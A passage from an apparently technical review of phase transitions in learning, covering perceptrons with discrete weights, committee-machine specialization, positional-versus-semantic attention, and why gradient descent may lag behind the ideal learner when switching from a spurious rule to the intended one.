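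The copies are a mathematical device, but their overlaps describe actual students. *q* is the typical overlap between two randomly chosen students that fit the data, and *r* is the typical overlap between one of those students and the teacher. In this problem the two are equal, because the teacher's weights came from the same coin flips that define the set of possible students. Given the data, the teacher is therefore equally likely to be any student that fits them.

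### The jump without noise

The calculation gives the logarithm of the number of survivors, per weight, as a function of the overlap *r*. This function has two peaks, one at *r* below 1 and one at *r* = 1. The second always has height zero because only one student is there. As α grows, the first peak sinks, reaching zero at α ≈ 1.245. At that point no wrong students remain, and the predicted error drops from about 26%, at an overlap of about 0.69, to zero. With 1,000 weights, this happens at about 1,245 examples.

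This is close to the minimum. The teacher's weights contain *N* bits of information and each label supplies at most one bit, so no method could identify the teacher with α below 1.

According to the replica-symmetric formula, the peak at *r* below 1 remains as a metastable solution until α reaches 1.492, the spinodal. Calculations that allow for unequal overlaps put the spinodal higher. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, obtained 1.67, correcting the 1.63 that Seung and colleagues had reported. The location of the jump is much less disputed.

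Györgyi predicted the jump with the replica method in 1990. The same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung argued in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that discrete weights can produce a discontinuous transition to perfect generalization. They supported this with theory and simulations, and found that the perfect solution coexists with a metastable one for intermediate amounts of data.

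Neither prediction was a proof. Baum and Lyuu soon proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that generalization is almost certainly perfect at α = 2.0821, and Lyuu and Rivin lowered the threshold to 1.448. These bounds give a value of α by which the error must have reached zero, but they don't show that it gets there by a jump. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point this out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, but add that computers had checked every possible student in perceptrons of up to 32 weights, with results consistent with a jump at 1.245.

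Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of single-layer models, provided that the learner uses the true distribution of the teacher's weights and the true labelling process. Their proof connects the original problem, step by step, to a much simpler one in which the learner sees each weight separately through random noise. They show that, for a suitable path between the two problems, the terms that would make the formula wrong vanish as *N* grows.

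Barbier and colleagues put the jump at 1.249 examples per weight instead of 1.245, a difference of four examples for a network with 1,000 weights. The formula is the same, so the difference presumably comes from evaluating its integrals numerically, a step for which they did not prove error bounds.

They also describe a perceptron with a more extreme jump. Its output depends only on whether the weighted sum is far from zero, in either direction, with the cutoff chosen so that both labels are equally common. An ideal learner does no better than guessing until α = 1, which is exactly the minimum number of examples set by the counting argument, and makes no errors above that.

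### Why discrete weights matter

If the weights can take any value, the jump disappears. We can see this by repeating the high-noise calculation for a student and teacher whose weight vectors have a fixed length but can point in any direction. The error formula is unchanged. The entropy becomes ½ ln(1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>), which measures how much of the sphere of possible directions lies at overlap *R*. Setting the slope of the free energy to zero now gives only one solution, and the error is

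ε = (1/π) arctan(π/βα).

The error falls smoothly, from 34% at βα = 1.69 to 31% at 2.08 and 10% at 10. Without noise, the error of a randomly chosen surviving student in the classical perceptron with continuous weights also falls smoothly, approaching 0.625/α for large α. Barbier and colleagues found a smooth curve too, for a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the rest follow a normal distribution.

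The two cases differ in which students lie close to the teacher. With continuous weights, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher than the current survivors, with slightly lower error, so the surviving region shrinks continuously around the teacher as examples accumulate. Perfect generalization is not a minimum of the free energy at any finite α, because the entropy falls to minus infinity as *R* approaches 1.

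With weights of ±1, even the students closest to the teacher make too many errors to fit the whole training set. A student that differs from the teacher in one weight has an error of about 0.64/√*N*. With *N* = 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, it would make about 20 mistakes on the training set, and its chance of making none is about one in 700 million. There are only 1,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them fit every example. Each student with a quarter of its weights wrong is far less likely to fit every example, but there are so many of these students that the expected number that do is more than e<sup>150</sup>.

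Haussler and colleagues describe the wrong students that still fit the training data as a ring around the teacher. With high probability, all of these students have errors between an inner and an outer limit, which the formula puts at about 8% and 50% when α = 1. Only the teacher lies inside the ring, so the error can't shrink gradually to zero. It has to jump to zero when the training data rules out the last wrong students.

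### When the student cannot match the teacher

The jump also depends on there being a student that matches the teacher exactly. Sporre studied a student that receives only *N* of the teacher's inputs, so the teacher's extra inputs act like random noise on the labels. The error becomes (1/π) arccos(γ*R*), where γ is the square root of the ratio of student size to teacher size. This error stays above zero even when all the student's weights are right.

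In the high-noise calculation, when γ is above 0.965, the student still jumps to a good solution, but it has some weights wrong and improves gradually from there towards the best possible performance. Below 0.965, the student improves steadily without a jump. A γ of 0.965 corresponds to a teacher about 7% larger than the student and an unavoidable error of about 8%. Without training noise, Sporre's best estimate of the cutoff is γ = 0.995, which corresponds to a teacher only 1% larger.

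| γ | Teacher larger by | Sample ratio at the jump (no training noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | 0% | 1.24 |
| 0.9990 | 0.2% | 1.29 |
| 0.9970 | 0.6% | 1.64 |
| 0.9952 | 1.0% | 1.83 (the jump disappears) |

The explanation again involves students whose weights are close to the teacher's. When the best student already makes errors, a few more wrong weights add little to them, so these students are no longer so much worse than the best one. The good region widens as the mismatch grows. If the mismatch is large enough, the good region already overlaps the poor one when it forms, leaving a single region that moves gradually toward better generalization. These figures are less secure than those for a matching student, because Seung and colleagues warned that their simpler approximations generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve when the student can't represent the rule.

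Whether the jump survives also depends on where the teacher and student differ. Sporre also studied a two-layer network in which several small perceptrons vote on the label. The jump to the best possible performance survives any amount of mismatch if the teacher has extra perceptrons but each receives the same inputs as the student's, whereas extra inputs remove the jump much as they do in a single perceptron. So the learning curve of a student that can't match its teacher exactly can still have a jump.

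### A jump with continuous weights

Like discrete weights, a periodic output can make near misses produce large errors. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) studies a perceptron with continuous weights and this kind of output. The perceptron computes the usual weighted sum *h*, but its label is the sign of sin(ω*h*) rather than the sign of *h*. The labels therefore alternate in parallel stripes across the input space, and the stripes narrow as the frequency ω increases. The network comes from a model of a quantum circuit, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, and the effect depends only on the periodic output.

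Learning is smooth at low frequencies, but a jump appears above a frequency of ω ≈ 1.944. At ω = 3, the jump occurs at α = 3.21, where the overlap rises from 0.006 to 0.968 and the error falls from almost exactly 50% to 19%. The error then declines smoothly, eventually as 0.625/α, the same as in the ordinary perceptron with continuous weights.

When the stripes are narrow, a student at a moderate angle to the teacher crosses them at effectively random points, so it gets half the labels wrong and slightly better alignment barely helps. The error starts to fall only when the student's stripes nearly line up with the teacher's. The many students at chance level therefore compete with the few close to the teacher, with little in between. Benatti and colleagues estimate that the critical α grows only with the logarithm of ω, because halving the stripe width requires about one more bit of precision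 in each weight, and each label supplies at most one bit.

This prediction comes from the replica method, and the formula still lacks a proof for ±1 inputs and an output with sudden steps. The formula also shows that training error can be misleading, because at any fixed α, a high enough frequency pushes the error on new inputs back to 50% while the students still label every training example correctly.

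### A crowd without a rival rule

The students in the poor phase don't share a rule, so that phase doesn't correspond to learning a single spurious one. Just before the noiseless jump, a typical survivor has about 85% of the teacher's weights right. Because *q* equals *r*, two typical survivors also match each other on about 85% of their weights. They share what can already be inferred about the teacher from the data, but their remaining mistakes differ.

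*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the same situation in terms of individual solutions. Below α ≈ 1.245, exponentially many students fit the data, and typical ones are isolated from each other. The teacher is isolated too, and only its lower error on new inputs distinguishes it from the rest.

Averaging the survivors' weights cancels many of their individual mistakes. The average has an overlap of √*r* with the teacher, which is about 0.83 just before the jump, and it mislabels about 19% of inputs, compared with 26% for a single survivor. Agents that had all learned the spurious rule "go right" in the coin game would still run past the coin if they voted on their moves, because they all make the same mistake.

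The perceptron therefore shows that increasing the amount of data, while keeping its composition and the network fixed, can suddenly take an ideal learner from partial to full knowledge of one rule. For the student to switch from one rule to another, the inputs or the architecture would have to provide a second pattern that a large share of the students could follow in the same way.

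## Can a network jump between two different mechanisms?

A hidden layer can provide the second pattern that a perceptron lacks. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit works like a small perceptron, and the output adds up their results. The units can all learn the same rough approximation of the task, or each can learn a different part of it. These are two mechanisms, or ways of computing the output, and which fits better can depend on the amount of data.

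### Hidden units that divide the work

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr worked this out in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* for a student network with *K* hidden units. Each unit applies a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the *N* inputs, and the network adds up the results and divides by √*K*. The teacher has the same form, with *K* random weight vectors. The calculation uses the same high-noise limit as for the perceptron, so only the product βα matters, where α is the number of examples per student weight, *n*/(*NK*).

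Two overlaps describe what a student unit has learned. *R* is its overlap with one teacher unit, its counterpart, and *S* is its overlap with each of the others. If *R* equals *S*, the unit has learned the same amount about every teacher unit. If *R* is larger than *S*, the unit has begun to copy its counterpart, which physicists call specialization. A perfect student has *R* = 1 and *S* = 0.

With little data, the unspecialized solution is the best one, and it can be surprisingly accurate. The S-shaped hidden functions are nearly linear around their centre. If they were exactly linear, the teacher's output would depend only on the sum of its weight vectors, and the student could match that sum without knowing any individual vector. When *K* is large, the linear part accounts for 3/π, or about 95%, of the variation in the teacher's output. The student's error starts at 0.333 and levels off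 at 0.015, which is the error it would have if it had learned all of the linear part and none of the rest.

Unlike the wrong students in the perceptron, the unspecialized students all learn roughly the same rule, which is a linear approximation to the teacher. They would all make the same mistakes wherever the teacher differs from that approximation.

More data favours specialization, but the type of transition depends on the number of hidden units. With two units, *R* and *S* stay equal until βα reaches about 23.7, and then the difference between them grows from zero. This continuous transition appears as a kink in the error curve. With three or more units, the transition is first-order.

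| Hidden units | Specialized solution appears at βα = | It becomes the best solution at | Unspecialized solution disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4π*K* |

In the limit of very many units, a unit's overlap with its counterpart jumps from near zero to about 0.75 at βα = 69.1, and the error falls from 0.015 to about 0.009. The unspecialized solution remains metastable well beyond this point. With 100 hidden units, it disappears only at about βα = 1,260, which is 18 times as many examples as the specialized solution needs to become the best.

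### Why two units differ from three

Biehl and colleagues trace the difference to a symmetry. Suppose that we swap the two units of a two-unit student. The network computes exactly what it did before, but *R* and *S* have changed places. The free energy therefore can't depend on the sign of the difference Δ = *R* − *S*, so near Δ = 0 it contains only even powers:

*F* ≈ *F*<sub>0</sub> + *a*Δ<sup>2</sup> + *b*Δ<sup>4</sup>.

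As data accumulates, *a* falls. While *a* is positive, the minimum is at Δ = 0. Once *a* is negative, the minimum moves to Δ = √(−*a*/2*b*), provided that *b* is positive. This Δ starts from zero and grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, matching the growth that Biehl and colleagues found.

With three or more units, no relabelling exchanges *R* and *S*. A positive Δ means that each student unit favours one teacher unit. A negative Δ means that each student unit neglects one teacher unit and leans equally on all the others, which is a different arrangement. The free energy can then contain an odd power:

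*F* ≈ *F*<sub>0</sub> + *a*Δ<sup>2</sup> − *c*Δ<sup>3</sup> + *b*Δ<sup>4</sup>.

The new term creates a second minimum at a positive Δ. This minimum is as low as the first when *a* = *c*<sup>2</sup>/4*b*, where Δ = *c*/2*b*. Since *a* is still positive there, the unspecialized solution is also a minimum, and the best solution jumps from one minimum to the other.

The exact results hold only for very noisy training, but simulations with less noise showed the same pattern. In Biehl and colleagues' simulations of networks with 50 inputs, two-unit students were unspecialized with the equivalent of 1,875 examples and specialized with 5,000. Four-unit students were unspecialized with 7,500 and specialized with 15,000.

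Later work has extended the result to other networks. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) allow any activation function (the function each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) and do not need the high-noise limit. They again find that specialization requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the transition can change from continuous to discontinuous. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study networks whose hidden layer is about as wide as the input. Their student at first learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, then switches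 discontinuously to matching the weights themselves. If the activation function is quadratic, this switch occurs only when the weights are discrete, as in the perceptron. With more complicated functions, it can also occur when the weights are continuous.

### A cubic part on top of a linear one

In the committee machine, the linear rule emerges from the hidden units' S-shape. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, built one into the teacher explicitly. Their teacher multiplies the inputs by a hidden weight vector to get a number *u*, and outputs

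*y* = *u* + ε(*u*<sup>3</sup> − 3*u*).

The inputs are random and normally distributed, so the linear part *u* and the cubic part *u*<sup>3</sup> − 3*u* are uncorrelated. With ε = −0.3, the value in the main experiments, the cubic part contributes about 35% of the variation in the output. The student has 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, and is trained on 3,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 such students with noisy gradient descent, for long enough that the weights should follow the Bayesian posterior.

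At first, every hidden unit has only a small overlap with the teacher's vector. Together, these small overlaps can reproduce much of the linear part but little of the cubic part. The transition is first-order because, when it occurs, a single unit is as likely to have an overlap near +1 or −1 as one near zero, and very unlikely to have one in between.

The student's output does not jump, however, because once some units align with the teacher, the remaining error shrinks, and the other units gain less by aligning. Aligned and unaligned units therefore coexist over a range of conditions, as droplets and vapour do in a closed vessel. The cubic part of the output starts to grow at a definite point and then rises gradually as more units align.

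The main plot of this result has the variance σ<sup>2</sup> of the training noise on its horizontal axis, rather than the number of examples. The cubic part begins to appear when σ<sup>2</sup> falls to about 0.18. In the theory, the number of examples *n* matters only through the ratio *n*/σ<sup>2</sup>, so halving the noise variance has the same effect as doubling the data. The observed transition corresponds to a ratio of about 16,700. If the equivalence holds, a student trained with σ<sup>2</sup> = 0.3 would make the same transition at about 5,000 examples.

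Rubin and colleagues also ran an experiment with only 600 examples, where the theory's approximations are less accurate. They triggered the transition by narrowing the hidden layer from 2,800 units to 700. A similar calculation for addition on a clock face with 401 hours also varies the noise, because its training set already contains every possible sum. The work's prediction that the amount of data alone can drive a first-order transition is therefore well supported, but the reported experiments don't test it by changing only the number of examples.

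Learning the linear part seems to help with the cubic part. An infinitely wide network, whose hidden units don't adapt to the task, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it treats all cubic functions of the 150 inputs as equally likely. The students needed 3,000. Rubin and colleagues explain that the easy linear part reveals the teacher's direction, which the hidden units can then reuse to learn the cubic part.

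The student keeps the linear part when it learns the cubic one, and a specialized committee machine keeps the linear approximation and corrects its errors. Both networks refine their first rule. Going from "go right" to "go to the coin" would mean replacing the first rule with another.

### From position to meaning

The closest theoretical match to such a replacement is *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies an attention layer, a component of language models that replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence with a weighted average of all the tokens. Each token is represented by *d* numbers. The weights can depend on where the tokens are in the sentence (positional attention) or on what the tokens are (semantic attention).

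The sentences in the model have just two tokens, **x**<sub>1</sub> and **x**<sub>2</sub>, both made of random numbers. The student adds a fixed vector **p** to the token in first position and subtracts it from the token in second position, so that position leaves a mark on the input. It has a single trainable weight vector **Q**, which turns each marked token into one number:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = **Q**·(**x**<sub>1</sub> + **p**)/√*d* and *s*<sub>2</sub> = **Q**·(**x**<sub>2</sub> − **p**)/√*d*.

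The score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. An operation called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight that token 1 gives to itself comes out as

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>))),

and the rest goes to token 2.

If **Q** points along **p**, position mostly determines the weights. Leaving aside the tokens' own contribution, *s*<sub>1</sub> is a fixed number *a* and *s*<sub>2</sub> is −*a* for every sentence. Each token then has the same fixed weight on itself, 60% when *a* is 0.45. If **Q** is at right angles to **p**, the weights depend only on the tokens themselves.

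The teacher mixes both kinds of attention. Its attention weights are

(1 − ω) × (semantic weights) + ω × (fixed positional weights).

The teacher's semantic weights use the same formula as the student's, with a hidden random vector **Q**<sub>\*</sub> and no position vectors. Its positional weights are always 60% for the token itself and 40% for the other token. The teacher uses only meaning at ω = 0 and only position at ω = 1.

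Two overlaps show which mechanism the student uses. The overlap θ measures how closely **Q** aligns with the teacher's vector **Q**<sub>\*</sub>, and *m* measures how closely it aligns with the position vector **p**. Cui and colleagues looked for minima of the training loss, which includes a small penalty on large weights. The two that matter are a positional solution, where θ is zero and *m* is positive, and a semantic solution, where θ is positive and *m* is zero.

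With everything else fixed, including the teacher's mixture, the sample ratio α, here the number of sentences divided by *d*, determines which solution has the lower loss. The global minimum is positional below a threshold α<sub>c</sub> and semantic above it. At the threshold, one overlap drops to zero and the other rises from zero in a single step, so the transition is first-order.

The amount of data can change which solution fits best here because neither solution fits the teacher's mixture exactly, and because the student has about as many weights as examples, so it partly fits chance features of the sample. If one of two fixed rules fit every label, a single disambiguating example would be enough to separate them. The two solutions probably appear in this order because the inputs give the student the direction **p** directly, while it has to find **Q**<sub>\*</sub> among *d* dimensions,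 which takes a number of examples comparable to *d*.

Cui and colleagues checked the theory with ω = 0.3 and *d* = 1,000. They trained students by gradient descent for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) and averaged each point over 24 instances of the problem. The two overlaps, the training loss, and the error on new sentences all agreed well with the predictions. The error dropped noticeably once the student used meaning.

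The threshold rises with ω. When position accounts for more of the teacher's attention, the semantic part affects the labels less, so the student needs more sentences to learn it. The transition still occurred after several changes to the model. It required more data when the two tokens were correlated, and when the student had two separate weight vectors instead of using **Q** twice. Adding a trainable matrix that transforms each token before the averaging made little difference.

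Cui and colleagues also compared the attention layer with a much simpler model that can only use position. This model is a table of four fixed weights, which even a modest sample determines almost perfectly. Below α<sub>c</sub>, the attention layer made larger errors than the table. It became more accurate than the table only at a second threshold, which was never lower than α<sub>c</sub> in any setting they tried. At small sample sizes, then, the attention layer relies on position but uses it less well than a simpler model could.

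### Whether position is a spurious rule here

This result can partly be read as a switch from a spurious rule to the intended one, with position as the shortcut and meaning as the goal. Even a purely semantic teacher makes a token attend more to itself than to the other token, on average, because a token's score with itself is a square and so never negative. With the settings of the main experiment, the average weight a token puts on itself is about 56%. A student that always gave each token 56% of its own attention would therefore be roughly right without using the tokens' content, as a shortcut would.

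The teacher in the experiment, however, uses both position and meaning. At ω = 0.3, position determines 30% of its attention weights, so a student that uses position has learned part of the task. The student that switches to meaning sets *m* to zero and loses that part. If the designers wanted the teacher's full behaviour, neither solution would be the intended rule. Cui and colleagues found no solution with lower loss that combined the two. When they gave the student a second weight vector and started one vector at each solution, it did only about as well as the better of the two.

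The model also has no equivalent of the disambiguating fraction *p* in the coin game. Every sentence carries some evidence about both kinds of attention, and ω sets how strongly each affects the label. A closer match would use a teacher that attends only to meaning and inputs where position predicts the right answer in all but a fraction *p* of sentences. We could then measure how many sentences it takes, at a given *p*, for the model to stop using the positional rule.

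A change of mechanism does not have to change the learned rule either. Cui and colleagues show this with a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that counts how often each letter appears in a sequence of 15. In one version of the trained network, the attention weights are nearly the same for every sequence, and a later layer does the counting. In another, identical letters attend to each other. Both versions are close to 100% accurate on new sequences, so a network that moved from one to the other would hardly change its behaviour on them. In the mixed-teacher model, the two solutions give different outputs, so a switch would be visible in the model's behaviour.

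### Starting near a solution and starting at random

The good agreement between theory and experiment also depended on where training began. Cui and colleagues started the student's weights at the position vector to reach the positional solution, and at the teacher's own vector **Q**<sub>\*</sub>, which no real learner would know, to reach the semantic one. The experiment therefore confirms that the two minima exist and that their losses cross where the theory predicts, but it does not show that a student trained in the usual way would change mechanism at that point.

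In a separate test, they varied the random starting weights, with ω = 0.3 and a sample ratio of 2. They trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, for 2,500 epochs and plotted 140 runs. With *d* = 100, some runs ended in the positional solution and others in the semantic one, so the same amount of data led to different mechanisms depending on the random start. The semantic solution became harder to find as *d* increased toward the size at which the theory is exact. At larger *d*, fewer runs reached the semantic solution than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither.

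*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a different task. An attention layer sees a sequence of random tokens and has to output, at each position, the token just before it. The layer can average over all the tokens equally, which captures only how common each token is in the sequence, or it can attend to the preceding token and copy it. Every label follows the copying rule, so averaging is a poor approximation. In a sequence of 25 tokens, it can account for only about 4% of the variation in the correct outputs.

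They trained networks on datasets of different sizes. With softmax attention, the best solution jumped from averaging to copying at about 300 sequences, and the loss dropped abruptly. The jump appeared as predicted both with Adam and with a method that samples from the Bayesian posterior, and every softmax network trained with Adam reached the global minimum. In this case, more data of the same kind was enough to change which mechanism ordinary training produced.

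The difference is probably due partly to how much each network has to find. Lavie and colleagues' copying pattern is the same one-position shift whatever the tokens are, while Cui and colleagues' student has to find an arbitrary direction in a space that grows with the model. Averaging also leaves much more error than a typical shortcut does. "Go right" earned the coin agents nearly all the available reward, so they had far less error to reduce by switching to another rule.

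The jump disappeared without softmax, so a small change in architecture can determine whether the same task produces one. In linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, averaging appears through a continuous transition (at about 23 sequences, according to the theory), and copying then takes over gradually around 320. Symmetry matters here, as it did for the committee machine. Reversing the sign of both the attention weights and the output weights leaves a linear attention network's output unchanged, so averaging can grow smoothly from zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so their sign can't be reversed.

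Random starts also worked in a model whose transition is continuous. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies layers with several attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The layer has to pick out the one informative token in a sequence of ten. That token carries a constant pattern and a second pattern whose sign flips at random. Two identical heads can use the constant pattern, but to use the flipping pattern, one head has to look for the positive version and the other for the negative. The heads' overlap with the flipping pattern is zero below a critical sample ratio and grows from zero above it. Swapping the two heads has the same effect as reversing the pattern's sign, which is the same kind of symmetry as in the two-unit committee machine.

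With 2,000 numbers per token, training from ten random starts gave the errors and overlaps that the theory predicted for the global minimum. We would expect this if metastable solutions are the main obstacle, because this kind of continuous transition leaves no separate poor minimum where training could get stuck.

When the informative token carried several varying patterns of different strengths, the heads learned them from strongest to weakest as the amount of data grew. Catteau and colleagues point out that this preference for the stronger pattern comes from the best solutions, not from the path that training takes. However, if the penalty on large weights was weak, the heads could also differ just because they had fit accidents of the sample. In that state they had not learned the flipping pattern, which required more data. A difference in how two heads behave therefore does not by itself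 show that the network has learned a new mechanism that works on new inputs.

Catteau and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained BERT-Small, a small model that fills in missing words, from scratch on fixed sets of sentences from books and Wikipedia, with five runs at each dataset size. They measured how often the best attention head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. Heads that made these links emerged sharply over a characteristic range of dataset sizes, and the model's error on held-out text also changed abruptly as the dataset grew.

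The experiment comes close to varying only the amount of data, since the source of the text and the architecture stayed the same. However, it compares the checkpoints with the lowest error on held-out text from each run, not models at the global minimum of the training loss. The results varied most between runs near the point where the grammatical heads emerged. Catteau and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of a phase transition and suggest repeating the experiment with models of several sizes.

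## Does gradient descent switch when the best solution does?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, so it can reach a better solution only through the weight settings in between. If those settings are all worse than the current one, the network can keep its current solution long after a better one has appeared.

This effect can be very strong in the noisy perceptron with weights of ±1. At βα = 1.69, where the poor phase and the perfect solution are equally probable, students in the poor phase have an overlap of about 0.58 with the teacher. To reach an overlap of 1, a student that changes one weight at a time must cross a barrier at about 0.96, where the free energy per weight is about 0.055 higher than in the poor phase. With 1,000 weights, the training process is about e<sup>55</sup>, or 10<sup>24</sup>, times less likely to be at this barrier than in the poor phase,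 so crossing it would take an enormous number of steps.

More data lowers the barrier. At βα = 1.90, the barrier is about 0.018 per weight, so the factor is e<sup>18</sup> for 1,000 weights and e<sup>178</sup> for 10,000. The barrier disappears at βα = 2.08, the spinodal. A large network of this kind should therefore switch only near that point, with about 23% more data than an ideal learner needs.

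These figures assume that training includes random noise. Without noise, gradient descent with small steps can't cross any barrier, however low. Computing each step from a random batch of examples adds some noise, which may be enough to cross low barriers but not barriers that grow with the size of the network.

### What a trapped learner would do

If a switch between rules is a first-order transition, trained models should need more data to switch than the posterior does. Between the critical dataset size and the spinodal, the rule a model learns should also depend on where training starts, as it did in the attention model with random starting weights.

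Adding data to a trained model should then give a different result from training a new model on all the data. Suppose developers train a model on a small dataset until it follows the spurious rule, then add examples of the same kind until the total passes the critical size. Training resumes from weights deep inside the spurious region, so the model should keep the spurious rule until the dataset reaches the spinodal. A new model trained on the combined dataset starts from random weights, and some starts may lead to the intended rule. Some new models should therefore learn the intended rule at a dataset size where all the continued models still follow the spurious one.

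The effect should also work in reverse. A model that has learned the intended rule from plenty of data should keep it if the developers remove some of the data and continue training. If the transition were continuous, we would expect none of these differences.

Restarting from new random weights doesn't always help. In the ±1 perceptron, random weights have almost no overlap with the teacher's, so the barrier still separates nearly every new student from the teacher.

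### Possible at 1.25, efficient at 1.49

Without noise, the teacher becomes the only student that fits the data at about 1.249 examples per weight. With 1,000 weights, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> students, too many for a computer to find the teacher by checking them all. Barbier and colleagues therefore compared the ideal learner with *message passing*, the best known fast method for this problem.

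Message passing keeps an estimate between −1 and +1 for each weight. An estimate near zero means the weight could be either −1 or +1. The algorithm predicts the labels from these estimates, uses the errors to revise them all, and repeats. It also subtracts a correction so that a weight's earlier estimate isn't counted again as new evidence. In a very large perceptron, a simple formula gives the overlap after each round from the overlap before it. The overlap starts at zero and rises until the formula no longer changes it.

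These resting points are exactly the stationary points of the free energy. As long as the metastable solution exists, message passing reaches it first and stops. Above the spinodal, which Barbier and colleagues put at α ≈ 1.493, message passing reaches the teacher. Earlier physicists had calculated the spinodal but hadn't connected it to any algorithm.

With 1,000 weights, 1,249 examples determine the answer, but message passing needs 1,493 to find it, about 20% more. In the range between, called the *hard phase*, more computing time doesn't help message passing because further rounds leave its estimates unchanged.

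The gap is wider for the perceptron whose label depends only on whether the weighted sum is far from zero. An ideal learner identifies the rule at α = 1, while message passing does no better than guessing until α = 1.36 and needs α = 1.566 to identify the rule. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this task. It learned the rule only approximately and needed far more examples and many more iterations than message passing.

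### Whether later algorithms have narrowed the gap

No algorithm seems to have narrowed the gap for the ±1 perceptron since 2017. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, still put the limit at about 1.49. They note that simulations of replicated annealing, in which several students search at random while attracting one another, point to the same limit. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* also describes a range from roughly 1.0 to 1.5 in which four known algorithms fail.

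*Improving Generalization by Permutation Routing Across Model Copies* (Kashiwamura and Leleu, 2026) is the newest attempt. They train several copies of a network, computing each copy's errors with weights borrowed from the others, and then merge the copies into one. In perceptrons with 1,000 weights and sample ratios from 1.2 to 1.9, this lowered the error on new inputs more than replicated annealing did. They don't claim that it lowers the threshold for finding the teacher.

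Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm fails in the hard phase, and one is known to succeed on a puzzle called XOR-SAT, in which each clue gives the parity of a few hidden bits. Benedetti and colleagues point out that the puzzle's metastable phase extends far beyond the number of clues needed to determine the answer, yet a computer can solve it quickly by treating the clues as linear equations and eliminating one unknown at a time. This method depends on the puzzle's exact algebra, so it is unlikely to help gradient descent.

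The gap can also be much wider than 20%. Benedetti and colleagues studied ±1 perceptrons whose label changes sign several times as the weighted sum increases. Usually the average of all inputs labelled +1 leans slightly towards the teacher's weights, which gives an algorithm something to start from. In one version, the label changes sign at −γ, 0 and γ, and the average no longer leans towards the weights when γ is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. Near this value, the number of examples per weight that message passing needs is about 0.68 divided by γ's distance from the value, so it grows without limit as γ gets closer. If γ is off by 0.01, message passing needs about 68 examples per weight.

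Hidden layers can produce a gap too. *The committee machine* (2018) reports that networks with many hidden units have a large hard phase, in which the data determine the specialized solution but the paper's message-passing algorithm can't find it.

### A threshold for gradient descent itself

Message passing is a favourable benchmark because it uses the true form of the teacher and the labelling rule. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) derived a threshold for gradient descent on an ordinary two-layer network. The inputs are normally distributed in *d* dimensions, but the label depends on only a few hidden directions. Each step uses the gradient over the full training set and updates only the first layer.

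Some hidden directions are easy to learn and others are hard. If the label is a typical symmetric function of two hidden numbers, such as their product plus their sum, the direction of their sum is easy because the average label depends on whether the sum is high or low. The direction of their difference is hard because swapping the two numbers reverses the difference without changing the label.

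Montanari and Wang prove that gradient descent learns essentially nothing about the hard directions in any fixed number of steps as *d* grows. They then examine the curvature of the loss at the point reached by training. Only above a certain sample ratio does a direction of downward curvature point towards the hard directions, and the network can then start to move along it. They give an exact formula for this ratio and fully prove that the curvature changes there.

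They have not proved that gradient descent learns the hard directions above this threshold and fails below it. Learning them takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of *d*, and the proof does not cover that many steps, so the only support for this claim is a heuristic argument and simulations.

The main simulation trains a one-neuron network on phase retrieval, in which the label is the square of the input's projection onto a single hidden direction, so the projection's sign is lost. Montanari and Wang tried four input dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs per setting, and counted a run as successful if the neuron's overlap with the hidden direction reached 0.5. The formula predicts a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension, and the success rates of randomly initialized networks matched it well.

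The best algorithms need only 0.5 examples per dimension to start learning the direction, a twelfth as many. No method can do better than 0.5, even with unlimited computing time, so a hard phase doesn't explain the gap. The random start alone doesn't explain it either. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves that message passing can start from random values, begin to learn above 0.5, and recover the direction almost exactly above about 1.13. The number of rounds message passing needs to begin learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

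Montanari and Wang trace the lag to how the network weights its examples. The curvature of the loss acts like a statistical test for the hidden direction, and the loss and activation functions determine how much each example counts in that test. The standard choices of these functions make the test a poor one. Starting the neuron from the result of the best such test reduced the required data about fivefold.

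A feature becomes learnable at the threshold, but learning is slow just above it because the downward curvature there is very slight. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps would therefore see the feature appear only at a dataset size larger than the threshold.

### A shortcut that gets there first

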